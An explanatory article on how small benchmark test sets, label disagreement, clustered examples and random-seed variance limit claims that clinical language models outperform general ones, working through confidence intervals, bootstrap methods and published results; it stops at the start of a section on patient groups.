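# How small benchmark datasets limit what comparisons of clinical language models can show

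## What do comparisons of clinical language models measure, and on how much data?

A clinical language model is a language model trained on medical text so that it works better on the notes doctors and nurses write about patients. Hospitals and researchers use such models to extract diagnoses and drugs from discharge summaries, sort records by condition, or find patients who might qualify for a trial. Models without special medical training can do the same work, so developers of a new clinical model usually report its scores alongside those of one or more general models on the same medical tasks. The clinical model often scores one or two percentage points higher.

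In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) took ModernBERT, a general English model, and trained it further on medical articles and hospital notes. They tested both versions on five medical tasks, one of which was to mark clinical events in sentences from chest X-ray reports. On that task's 152 test sentences, the medical version scored 95.1 and the original 94.0. Another team's medical adaptation of ModernBERT scored 93.7.

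The 1.1-point gap could show that medical training helps only if it reappeared on other chest X-ray sentences and after a second training run of each model. The two models should also differ in little besides their medical training, and neither should have trained on the test sentences. Sounack and colleagues used the same design for both models. Other comparisons are less controlled. *The Word and the Way* (He, Frei and Schmitt, 2026) compares German medical models with GeBERTa, a general model with a different internal design, and notes that GeBERTa's training text included one of the five test datasets. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, trained on about two million notes from a Boston hospital without removing the few that recur in their tests, an overlap they judged too small to matter.

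### How a model becomes a clinical model

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing. Developers feed the model a very large body of text, hide some of the words, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it fills the gaps well. The text needs no labeling because the hidden words are the right answers. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which many medical models are based on, was pretrained this way on books and Wikipedia. A model pretrained mostly on web pages, books and encyclopedias is called a general-domain model.

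Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to one task. The developer adds a small output layer and continues training on examples that people have labelled with the correct answer. The developer keeps some labelled examples, called the test set, out of training and uses them only to score the finished model.

Domain-adaptive pretraining is an optional step between the two. The developer takes a general-domain model and continues the gap-filling exercise on text from a single field. For medicine, that can mean biomedical text (research literature) or clinical text (what staff write about patients). Sounack and colleagues used 50.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of biomedical text and 2.8 billion of clinical text. Some teams skip the general model and pretrain from scratch on medical text, as He and colleagues did for two of their three models. A medically pretrained model's domain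 advantage is the amount by which it outscores a comparable general-domain model.

There are good reasons to expect such an advantage. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, typos, negations and local habits of phrasing, as *CardioLM* (Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2026) points out. One note in a widely used dataset begins "T1DM: x 7yrs, h/o DKA x 6", meaning type 1 diabetes for seven years and a history of six episodes of diabetic ketoacidosis. Little on the open web looks like that, and *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) says general pretraining text contains so few health records because of privacy constraints. Ordinary words also shift their meaning in hospital notes. Alsentzer and colleagues looked up the words closest to "discharge" inside two models. In BioBERT, which had trained on research articles, they were "admission",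 "wave" and "sight", whereas in their own model, after training on hospital notes, they all related to hospital routine.

Claims that pretraining on medical text gives a model an advantage have to rest on task scores, because a model can get better at predicting such text without scoring better on tasks. Danu and colleagues continued pretraining models in seven languages on cardiology and biomedical text, then measured how well each model predicted the words of such text. The error measure fell substantially in most languages, in one case by a factor of eight. But when they fine-tuned the models to find diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs in case reports, the scores changed by at most four points, and the gains were mainly in languages whose starting model had seen little biomedical text.

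### The tasks and the scores

Most comparisons use some mixture of three tasks. In named entity recognition, the model marks stretches of text and gives each a type. In "started metoprolol 25 mg", for example, metoprolol is a drug and 25 mg a strength. In document classification, the model assigns a label to a whole text. A standard example is the smoking-status task, published in 2006 by the American research programme i2b2, in which the model labels a patient's record as never smoked, former smoker, current smoker, smoker at an unclear time, or unknown. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) introduced MedNLI, the inference dataset that contains the diabetes note above. The note goes on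 to attribute the episodes to poor use of medication, so it contradicts its partner sentence, "The patient maintains strict glucose control".

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. It suits MedNLI, where the three labels are equally common, but it misleads when one label dominates, as in the smoking-status test set. *Building a tobacco user registry by extracting multiple smoking behaviors* lists that set's 104 records as 63 unknown, 16 never smokers, 11 former smokers, 11 current smokers and 3 who smoked at an unclear time. A program that always answered "unknown" would be 61 percent accurate.

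F1 corrects for this by combining two quantities. Precision is the share of the items the model flagged that are right, recall is the share of the right items that it flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

He and colleagues tested models on JSynCC, a set of German textbook case reports that a model must label by medical specialty. The test set contains 81 correct labels, and each model's counts can be calculated from the published precision and recall. Their best model on this task, a medical model, assigned 86 labels, 79 of them correct, for a precision of 91.9, a recall of 97.5 and an F1 of 94.6. GeistBERT, a general-domain model, assigned 81 labels, 75 of them correct, for an F1 of 92.6. The medical model's two-point lead comes from four more correct labels and one more wrong one.

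When a task has several labels, researchers must also choose how to combine them into one F1 score. He and colleagues pooled the counts for all labels before computing F1 (micro-F1). *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models* (Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, 2024), which compared general and medical models on the smoking task among others, computed F1 for each label and took the plain average (macro-F1). This gives a label with 3 test records the same weight as one with 63. The program that always answers "unknown" gets a macro-F1 of about 15 percent. However, macro-F1 also lets a few records with a rare label change the score substantially. Suppose a model correctly identifies one of the three "smoker" records and raises no false alarms for that label. Getting a second one right adds one point to its accuracy and about six points to its macro-F1.

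Named entity recognition scores also depend on what counts as a correct match. Under strict scoring, a predicted entity with one extra word is an error. When Danu and colleagues relaxed that rule, F1 rose by 10 to 23 points for diseases, procedures and symptoms, many times the usual gap between a clinical model and a general one.

### Why the datasets are small

*Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning* (Spasic and Nenadic, 2020) reviewed 110 studies that applied machine learning to English clinical text. Most of the datasets had hundreds or thousands of documents, and many researchers used only a small fraction of the documents they had. One team used 562 out of 2.5 million. Most of the large datasets had labels that already existed, such as billing codes or a record of whether the patient returned to hospital.

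Privacy rules partly explain why clinical benchmarks are small. In the United States, the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two ways for a hospital to de-identify records under the HIPAA Privacy Rule. Under Expert Determination, a specialist certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes a fixed list of identifiers, such as names. Even de-identified notes do not circulate freely. The best-known public collection is MIMIC, the Boston hospital database that Alsentzer and colleagues used for training. To use it, a researcher must take a course in research on human subjects, become a credentialed user of the hosting site PhysioNet, and sign a data use agreement. The newer notes in *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) also require credentialed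 access. Sounack and colleagues had planned to test on the i2b2 collections, the customary benchmarks for clinical models, but found them unavailable and used other sets, the smallest of which has 55 test items.

The larger obstacle is labelling. For everyday language, researchers can pay crowd workers to write and label examples, which is how the general inference dataset SNLI grew to about 570,000 sentence pairs. Romanov and Shivade explain that this isn't possible for patient records, because access is restricted and the work needs medical training. Four clinicians spent six weeks on MedNLI and produced 14,049 pairs. Because time and money were limited, most pairs were labelled by only one clinician. When several experts label the same data, they often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than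 chance. In the MedNLI pilot, two radiologists reached 0.78. The lung specialists who labelled the smoking records reached 0.84, according to *Automated Detection of Substance-Use Status and Related Information from Clinical Text*. For DiaMed, a French set of case reports sorted by type of disease, four annotators averaged 0.45 in a first session and 0.71 in a second. When experts disagree this much, some of a one-point gap between models may reflect who labelled the data.

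The problem is worse for rare conditions, since a random sample of 1,000 notes will contain about one patient with a disease that affects one in a thousand. Researchers often respond by dropping the rare labels. When He and colleagues did this with JSynCC, they cut it from 867 documents to 534, and their test set still contains only one label for traumatology and two each for ophthalmology and anesthesiology.

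Small datasets also tend to come from few institutions. Most of the studies Spasic and Nenadic reviewed used records from the researchers' own institution. MedNLI draws on MIMIC notes about intensive-care patients, so it over-represents severe and complicated cases, according to *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021).

### What one point amounts to

The table lists the test sets of several common tasks. Many come from *DrBenchmark* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2024), which combines 20 French biomedical tasks. The fourth column shows how much accuracy rises when a model gets one more item right.

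| Test set | Task | Test items | One item, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantra-GSC, patents | Entity recognition | 10 | 10.0 | Labrak and colleagues |
| Mantra-GSC, drug labels | Entity recognition | 20 | 5.0 | Labrak and colleagues |
| Mantra-GSC, research abstracts and titles | Entity recognition | 20 | 5.0 | Labrak and colleagues |
| Social history sections | Entity recognition | 55 | 1.8 | Sounack and colleagues |
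| Smoking status | Classification | 104 | 0.96 | Sinha and colleagues |
| DEFT-2021, patient profile | Classification | 108 | 0.93 | Labrak and colleagues |
| Chest X-ray sentences | Entity recognition | 152 | 0.66 | Sounack and colleagues |
| DiaMed, type of disease | Classification | 154 | 0.65 | Labrak and colleagues |
| E3C, clinical cases | Entity recognition | 293 | 0.34 | Labrak and colleagues |
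| MedNLI | Inference | 1,422 | 0.07 | Romanov and Shivade |

A one-point difference in score corresponds to one patient record on the smoking-status task, one or two case reports on DiaMed, and about 14 sentence pairs on MedNLI. Alsentzer and colleagues reported that their best clinical model scored 82.7 percent on MedNLI, against 80.8 for BioBERT and 77.6 for the general BERT. The clinical model therefore got about 27 more pairs right than BioBERT and about 73 more than BERT. The 1,422 pairs are less varied than 1,422 unrelated pairs would be, because clinicians wrote three for each of 474 sentences they took from patient records.

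The fourth column is only a rough guide for entity recognition, because F1 counts entities and a sentence may contain several or none. The E3C figure must be wrong for at least one of its two tasks. Labrak and colleagues report 293 test items for both, but they describe one test set as an entire portion of the data and the other as a fifth of that same portion.

Some medical test sets are much larger. In the i2b2 2010 task, models mark medical problems, tests and treatments. The version that Alsentzer and colleagues used has 27,624 test sentences, though the whole dataset comes from only 871 documents. On this task, their clinical model scored 0.7 points higher than BioBERT and 3.7 points higher than BERT.

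Two sources of chance affect the difference between two models' scores. The first is the choice of test examples. The 104 smoking records are a sample of all the records that could have been used, and a different 104 would have included other easy and hard cases and given both models different scores. The second is the training run. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the random seed. The same model trained on the same data with a new seed gets a slightly different score. Published comparisons guard against these two sources unevenly. Sinha and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds, Sounack and colleagues reported the median of five, and Labrak and colleagues averaged four runs. Alsentzer and colleagues reported one score per model and task, with no measure of spread.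 Extra training runs don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test examples, and all five runs behind the chest X-ray result used the same 152 sentences.

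## How much does a score depend on which examples are in the test set?

A hospital that wants to sort its records by smoking status needs to know how a model will do on its own future records. The 104 test records of the i2b2 task stand in for those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this idea by treating test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. A model's true accuracy is the share of that population it would get right, and its test score is an estimate of that share.

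### The standard error of an accuracy score

A short calculation gives the size of this chance variation. Give each test example the value 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, and call the model's true accuracy p. Over many draws the average value is p. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from that mean. The distance is 1 − p when the model is right, which happens with probability p, and p when it is wrong, so the variance for one example is

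p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent examples add up, so the number of right answers among n examples has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When the test set is large, measured accuracies follow a normal (bell) curve around the model's true accuracy, p, and 95 percent of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. A 95 percent confidence interval is therefore the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error depends on p, which is unknown, so researchers use the measured accuracy to calculate it.

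If a model scores 85 percent on the 104 smoking records, the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 3.5 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends 6.9 points either side of the score, from 78.1 to 91.9. At the same score, the interval extends 5.6 points either side on the 154 test cases of DiaMed, the French diagnosis task, and 1.9 points on the 1,422 sentence pairs of MedNLI. The interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

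A one-point lead is small compared with any of these. It may still be meaningful, because when two models are tested on the same examples, an easier or harder set tends to raise or lower both scores together. A later section calculates the interval for the difference between the scores.

### Very small tests and scores near 100 percent

The normal interval can be unreliable for clinical data because it estimates the uncertainty in the measured accuracy from that accuracy itself. If a model correctly labels all 11 former smokers in the smoking test set, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 percent, even though 11 patients are too few to show that the model is always right. If the model gets 10 of the 11 right, the interval runs from 73.9 to 107.9 percent.

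Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of language models. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the bell curve.) They also found that the intervals are too narrow, which is harder to see. They simulated tests for models whose true accuracy they had set, then counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the supposed 95 percent interval did so 92.5 percent of the time. In Anglin's (2026) simulations for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, the figure often fell below 90 percent, and sometimes to 60 percent or lower, for high scores on fewer than 50 examples.

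The Wilson interval avoids most of this by turning the question round. It contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error worked out at that true accuracy and not at the observed one. For x right answers out of n, and with z = 1.96, its two ends are

(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For 10 right out of 11, the interval is (11.92 ± 2.68) / 14.84, or 62.3 to 98.4 percent. For 11 out of 11, it is 74.1 to 100 percent. Anglin points out that the centre of the interval is the accuracy after adding about four imaginary examples, half right and half wrong, which moves the centre away from 0 and 100 percent for small samples and hardly changes it for large ones.

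The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of right answers. For a perfect score on 11 questions, its lower end is the true accuracy at which a model would get all 11 right 2.5 percent of the time. Solving p¹¹ = 0.025 gives 71.5 percent. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because exact intervals are wider than they need to be, while Anglin considers either reasonable.

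The table shows both intervals for a score of 85 percent. By 1,422 examples, the choice of method hardly matters.

| Test examples | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.4 to 100.6 | 64.0 to 94.8 |
| 104 (smoking status) | 78.1 to 91.9 | 76.9 to 90.6 |
| 154 (DiaMed) | 79.4 to 90.6 | 78.5 to 89.8 |
| 1,422 (MedNLI) | 83.1 to 86.9 | 83.0 to 86.8 |

The sample size for recall is the number of test items that truly have the label, so a model's recall on former smokers is based on 11 records, not the full test set of 104.

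### The bootstrap for F1

F1 needs a different treatment because its denominator includes the number of false alarms, which changes from one test set to the next. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correctly flagged items, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed items.

Approximate formulas exist for the confidence interval of an F1 score. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, compute a Wilson interval for the simpler ratio TP / (TP + FP + FN) and convert its ends to F1. The best German model on the JSynCC specialty task had 79 true positives, 7 false positives and 2 false negatives. The ratio is 79/88, and its Wilson interval of 81.7 to 94.5 percent converts to an interval of 89.9 to 97.2 for the F1 of 94.6. This calculation treats each label as an independent draw and works only for pooled counts, so macro-F1 needs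 a more flexible method.

The usual choice is the percentile bootstrap. Its premise is that the test set resembles the population, so that drawing new samples from the test set imitates drawing new test sets from the population. The procedure is:

1. Run the finished model once on the test set and store, for each note, the counts of correct entities, false alarms and misses.
2. Draw as many notes as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. Some notes will come up two or three times, and on average more than a third won't come up at all.
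3. Add up the counts of the drawn notes and compute F1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the resulting F1 scores and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. With 1,000 scores, the interval runs from about the 25th to the 975th.

*RDMA* (2025), a paper on finding rare diseases in health records, uses this procedure with 1,000 resamples. A toy test set of five notes illustrates step 3.

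| Note | Correct entities | False alarms | Missed entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The five notes together have 10 correct entities, 2 false alarms and 4 misses, for an F1 of 76.9. A resample that contains note A twice and omits note C has an F1 of 90.3, while one that contains C twice and omits A has an F1 of 57.1.

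The bootstrap takes little work because it doesn't require retraining the model or labeling more data, but its intervals tend to be too narrow on small samples. A resample can only contain mistakes that the model made in the original test. If the model found all of the few rare entities in that test, its recall on them is perfect in every resample too. When Anglin simulated tests of 30 to 100 texts in which one text in ten carried the label, the bootstrap interval for F1 rarely contained the true value even 90 percent of the time. With 100 to 300 texts, it still often contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time.

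To correct bootstrap intervals that are too narrow, Anglin adds one imaginary correct flag, one false alarm, one miss and one correct rejection to the data before resampling. The intervals then contained the true score about 95 percent of the time in almost all conditions. Bowyer and colleagues also found bootstrap intervals for F1 too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian interval that likewise adds one to each of the four counts.

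Scores on larger test sets are still quite uncertain. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, bootstrapped the scores of nine kinds of model on three non-medical tasks, with test sets of 969 to 1,635 items. The standard deviation of F1 ranged from 0.6 to 1.7 points, an interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.3 points either side of the score.

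### Why notes, and not entities, are the unit to resample

In the toy example the model missed all three entities in note C. This is common in practice. A doctor who uses unusual abbreviations uses them throughout the note, so a model that misses one entity will probably miss the next. Three misses in one note therefore give less information about the model than three misses in three notes. Counting such observations as independent is an error that Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls pseudoreplication. The paper gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run and reports a sample size of a million.

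Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per cluster and ρ (rho) is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, the items can be treated as independent. If ρ is 1, every item in a cluster has the same outcome, so the cluster provides only as much information as one item. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

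MedNLI's sentence pairs come in 474 groups of three. If a model's results within a group were unrelated, the interval for a score of 85 percent would be 1.9 points either side, as computed above. If the model always got all three pairs right or all three wrong, the effective sample size would be 474 and the interval would be 3.2 points either side. The true interval is probably between the two.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on general reading-comprehension tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another such test, it raised the standard error by only 10 percent.

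*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) kept the number of test items fixed and varied the number of sources. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points on 100 school mathematics problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points on 100 problems from only 10 templates. The value of ρ was about 0.74 for problems from one template, but typically about 0.03 for programming tasks from one software project.

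For clinical notes, the remedy is to resample whole notes, as in the procedure above, so that all the entities in a note stay together. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) does this to avoid underestimating the uncertainty when several text spans come from one note. If a test set has several notes per patient, it makes sense to resample patients for the same reason.

In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested models that find names, dates and other identifying details in 1,381 notes from Stanford. Their best small model found 67 percent of the 82 web addresses, with an interval of 52 to 83 percent from resampling the notes 2,000 times. The simple formula, which treats the 82 addresses as independent, gives 57 to 77 percent. The note-level interval is about 1.5 times as wide, which would be expected from about 35 independent addresses.

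The effect can also be small. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical answers, resampling whole answers gave wider intervals than resampling the sections within them, but the ends of the intervals differed by at most 3 points of recall.

Resampling notes works badly when there are very few of them. In Qiu's mathematics tests, an interval made by resampling templates contained the true score 97 percent of the time with 50 templates, 93 percent with 20 and 85 percent with 10. Anglin found a similar problem with 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people. The intervals contained the true value more often when Anglin resampled people first, then texts within each person, and added an imaginary person with one success and one failure. Some of the French tests listed earlier have only 10 or 20 test items. For sets that small, Qiu estimates ρ from other data and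 widens the interval accordingly.

### Rare labels and macro-F1

Macro-F1 weights all labels equally, so its uncertainty depends heavily on the rarest one. On the smoking task this is "smoker", with 3 test records. If a model finds two of the three and raises no false alarms, its F1 on that label is 80, but the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 21 to 94 percent. Even if its precision stays perfect, its F1 on the label could lie anywhere from 34 to 97. The label makes up a fifth of macro-F1, so those three records alone leave about 12 points of uncertainty in the overall score, whereas they would affect accuracy by at most 3 points.

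About one bootstrap resample in twenty will contain no "smoker" record, so recall for that label will be undefined (zero divided by zero). Researchers have to choose how to handle these cases. *RDMA* counts undefined scores as zero, whereas Anglin discards resamples without a positive case. For macro-F1 with five labels, setting one label's score to zero can lower the result by up to 20 points.

Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the task. *Mining Severe Drug Hypersensitivity Reaction Cases in Pediatric Electronic Health Records* drops the "smoker" label, following earlier work, and tests on the remaining 101 records. *Automated Detection of Substance-Use Status and Related Information from Clinical Text* merges "smoker" with "current smoker". Either choice makes scores steadier, but macro-F1 scores are not comparable across versions of the task.

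The pattern also appears outside smoking records. In *IntLawNER* (2026), which tests entity recognition on 434 international law documents, two labels had 18 and 37 test examples, and their bootstrap intervals were 30 to 40 F1 points wide. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) examined 24 medical imaging tasks and found that reliable confidence intervals need more cases for macro averages than for micro averages. The number needed ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, metric and method.

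### What the interval leaves out

All of these methods measure only how much a score varies with which examples are drawn from a population like the test set. They assume the labels are correct. If annotators had mislabelled one example in ten at random, a model that was always right would score 90 percent, and a test set a hundred times larger would give a very narrow interval around 90.

Random labeling mistakes also shrink the measured gap between a better and a worse model. Consistent labeling habits can instead create a gap. The same annotators usually label both the training and test examples, so if they always resolve a doubtful case the same way, a model that reproduces their habits more closely will score higher without being more useful to a doctor.

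DiaMed's annotators, who chose among 22 disease chapters, varied widely in how much they agreed. Their average kappa was 0.45 in the first session and 0.71 in the second, but Labrak and colleagues report that kappa between individual pairs ranged from 0.31 to 0.68 in the first and from 0.55 to 1.00 in the second. Each session covered only 15 cases, so a single case moves a pair's raw agreement by almost 7 points, and the apparent improvement between sessions is uncertain. The margin of 5.6 points either side of an 85 percent score on DiaMed does not account for any of this disagreement.

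The interval also applies only to notes like those in the test set. The smoking records all come from one hospital network, Partners HealthCare, and the DiaMed cases from one journal, the *Pan African Medical Journal*. A test set may not be a random sample even of one hospital's notes. Posada and colleagues chose notes to cover a wide range of ages, ethnic groups and document types, so their dataset is more varied than Stanford's everyday records.

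For a claim about hospitals in general, the cluster to resample is the hospital. Most clinical test sets contain only one, so resampling cannot show how much a score would vary between hospitals. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a single software project and resampled by project, the interval contained the true score 0 percent of the time, because there was only one project to draw.

A model's score can differ widely between notes from two institutions. Posada and colleagues' best small model, trained on Stanford notes, found 79 percent of the hospital names in other Stanford notes (interval 75 to 82) and 39 percent of those in the 2014 i2b2 collection (interval 37 to 42).

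## How much does a score change when only the random seed changes?

A confidence interval calculated from the test set applies to only one trained model. Retraining with a new seed usually changes the score slightly, but sometimes by a lot. Any claim that a medical model is one point better than a general one therefore depends on how large that change is.

### What the seed controls

The seed sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples, which the program feeds to the model in small batches, adjusting the weights after each one. It often controls two more things:

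- **Dropout.** At each training step, the program switches off a random share of the model's internal values, often a tenth, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.
- **The data split, in many studies.** The seed may decide which labelled examples go into training and which go into the validation set, the examples a developer uses to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep.

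Not every study includes all four sources of variation, so figures for seed variance are not always comparable. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, a programming oversight kept the examples in the same order in every run. The reported spread therefore reflects only the starting weights, and the paper describes it as a lower bound. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each seed also drew a new sample of training reports, which adds another source of variation.

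### Why some runs fail outright

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) made the problem widely known in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four datasets from GLUE, a collection of general English language tasks, changing only the random seeds. Across 2,100 runs, the starting weights and the order of the training examples contributed about equally to the spread in scores. On the small datasets, many runs failed partway through training.

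*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) tested whether small datasets cause such failures, as researchers often assumed. It cut three GLUE training sets to 1,000 examples and trained the large version of BERT on each with 25 seeds. A run counted as failed if the finished model did no better than always giving the most common answer. After the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than with the full data. But when the models trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one run failed across the three tasks.

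The number of steps therefore mattered more than the number of examples. In batches of 16, three passes over 1,000 examples take about 190 steps, while three passes over the full version of QNLI, one of those tasks, take nearly 20,000.

Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to the early training steps. Training sends a correction signal, the gradient, backward from the output layer through the rest of the model. In failed runs, the gradient stayed large in the top layers but shrank to almost nothing in the lower ones, so most of the model stopped learning. One reason was that the standard recipe for BERT left out bias correction, a part of the training algorithm that keeps the first steps small. With the usual settings, bias correction multiplies the first step by 0.32, the tenth by 0.15 and the hundredth by 0.31. Without it, the early steps are several times larger, and an unlucky combination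 of starting weights and batches can push the model into a state it doesn't recover from.

To fix this, they restored bias correction and trained for 20 passes over the training data instead of three. The table shows scores over 25 seeds before and after these changes. The tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

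| Task | Training examples | Mean, before | Mean, after | Standard deviation, before | Standard deviation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 2,491 | 50.9 | 67.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| MRPC (F1) | 3,669 | 84.0 | 90.3 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 8,551 | 45.6 | 62.1 | 25.6 | 1.8 |

Better training settings removed most of the spread, but runs that fitted the training data equally well still got noticeably different scores on new examples. Outright failure is also less of a concern for smaller models. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in the base version of BERT, the size Alsentzer and colleagues used for their clinical model.

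### Recent measurements

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned two models with ten seeds each on tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The models were RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with about 350 million weights, and Llama3.2-3B, a newer model with about 3.2 billion. They fine-tuned the Llama model with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. They also measured agreement, the share of examples on which two runs of the same model gave the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of runs. The table shows some of their results.

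| Task | RoBERTa mean accuracy | RoBERTa standard deviation | RoBERTa agreement | Llama standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 0.09 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.0 | 0.38 | 95.6 | 0.14 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.3 | 0.89 | 92.9 | 0.56 |
| RTE, GLUE version | 85.0 | 1.48 | 91.1 | 3.34 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 72.9 | 16.67 | 70.1 | 2.77 |
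| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.1 | 7.35 | 86.8 | 1.62 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.0 | 16.83 | 64.9 | 5.17 |

RTE appears in both collections, but RoBERTa's standard deviation was 1.5 points on one version and 16.7 on the other, probably because the training settings differed. A mean of 72.9 with a standard deviation of 16.7 would result if about two-thirds of the runs scored near 85 and the rest near 50, the level of guessing. Llama's spread was smaller on most tasks, perhaps because LoRA changes few weights, but it was still 5 points on COPA.

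The agreement column helps to explain the smaller spreads. On a task with two possible answers, two runs disagree on an example exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If each run gets an example right with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single answer. Suppose the changes from run to run were unrelated across examples. The standard deviation of the score would then be

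√(disagreement rate / (2 × number of test examples))

GLUE scores usually come from a public development set, which has 278 examples for RTE. The runs disagreed on 8.9 percent of them, so the formula gives 1.3 points; the measured figure is 1.5. For MRPC, which has 409 examples, both figures are 0.9. In these two cases, answers that flip individually from one run to the next account for most of the seed variance. For the SuperGLUE version of RTE, the formula gives 2.3 points, but the measured figure is 16.7 because a failed run gets many examples wrong at once.

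A small test set increases the variance between seeds as well as the sampling error. On a yes-or-no task with 104 test records, the size of the smoking-status set, the 7 percent disagreement rate between runs on MRPC would produce a standard deviation of 1.8 points across seeds, even if every run were equally accurate on patients in general.

Weng and colleagues provide figures for models that decide whether a keyword in a radiology report, such as "fracture", is negated, as in "no evidence of fracture". They fine-tuned three models, including the clinical BERT from Alsentzer and colleagues, on 42 to 4,200 reports, and tested them on 1,200 others. They ran each of 420 combinations of model, training size, type of label and sampling method with three seeds. The median standard deviation of F1 across seeds was 1.5 points with 840 training reports or fewer and 0.6 points with 1,260 or more.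 The largest was 7.7 points, for a model trained on 252 reports.

These results are consistent with the finding that small training sets need not cause failures. Mosbach and colleagues kept the 1,000 training examples fixed, whereas each of Weng and colleagues' seeds drew a new sample of reports. A sample of 42 reports can easily be unrepresentative, which probably explains some of the extra spread. A hospital that labels a few hundred of its own notes faces the same uncertainty, so the wider spread is relevant to it. Bui and colleagues found only a weak relationship between training size and spread, with a correlation of −0.39 across RoBERTa's tasks.

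Seed variance also affects much larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B to reason in Greek. They built several versions of the training data and compared the results on 1,000 test questions. Then they retrained a single configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, wider than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

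They describe the variation from training as about twice the sampling error of their benchmark, which they put at ±3.4 points. This compares the range across runs with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95 percent margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. But this ratio is very uncertain, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low run also left out the requested final answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two. Other measurements hardly changed between seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, typically for 132 to 152 words.

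### Patient groups

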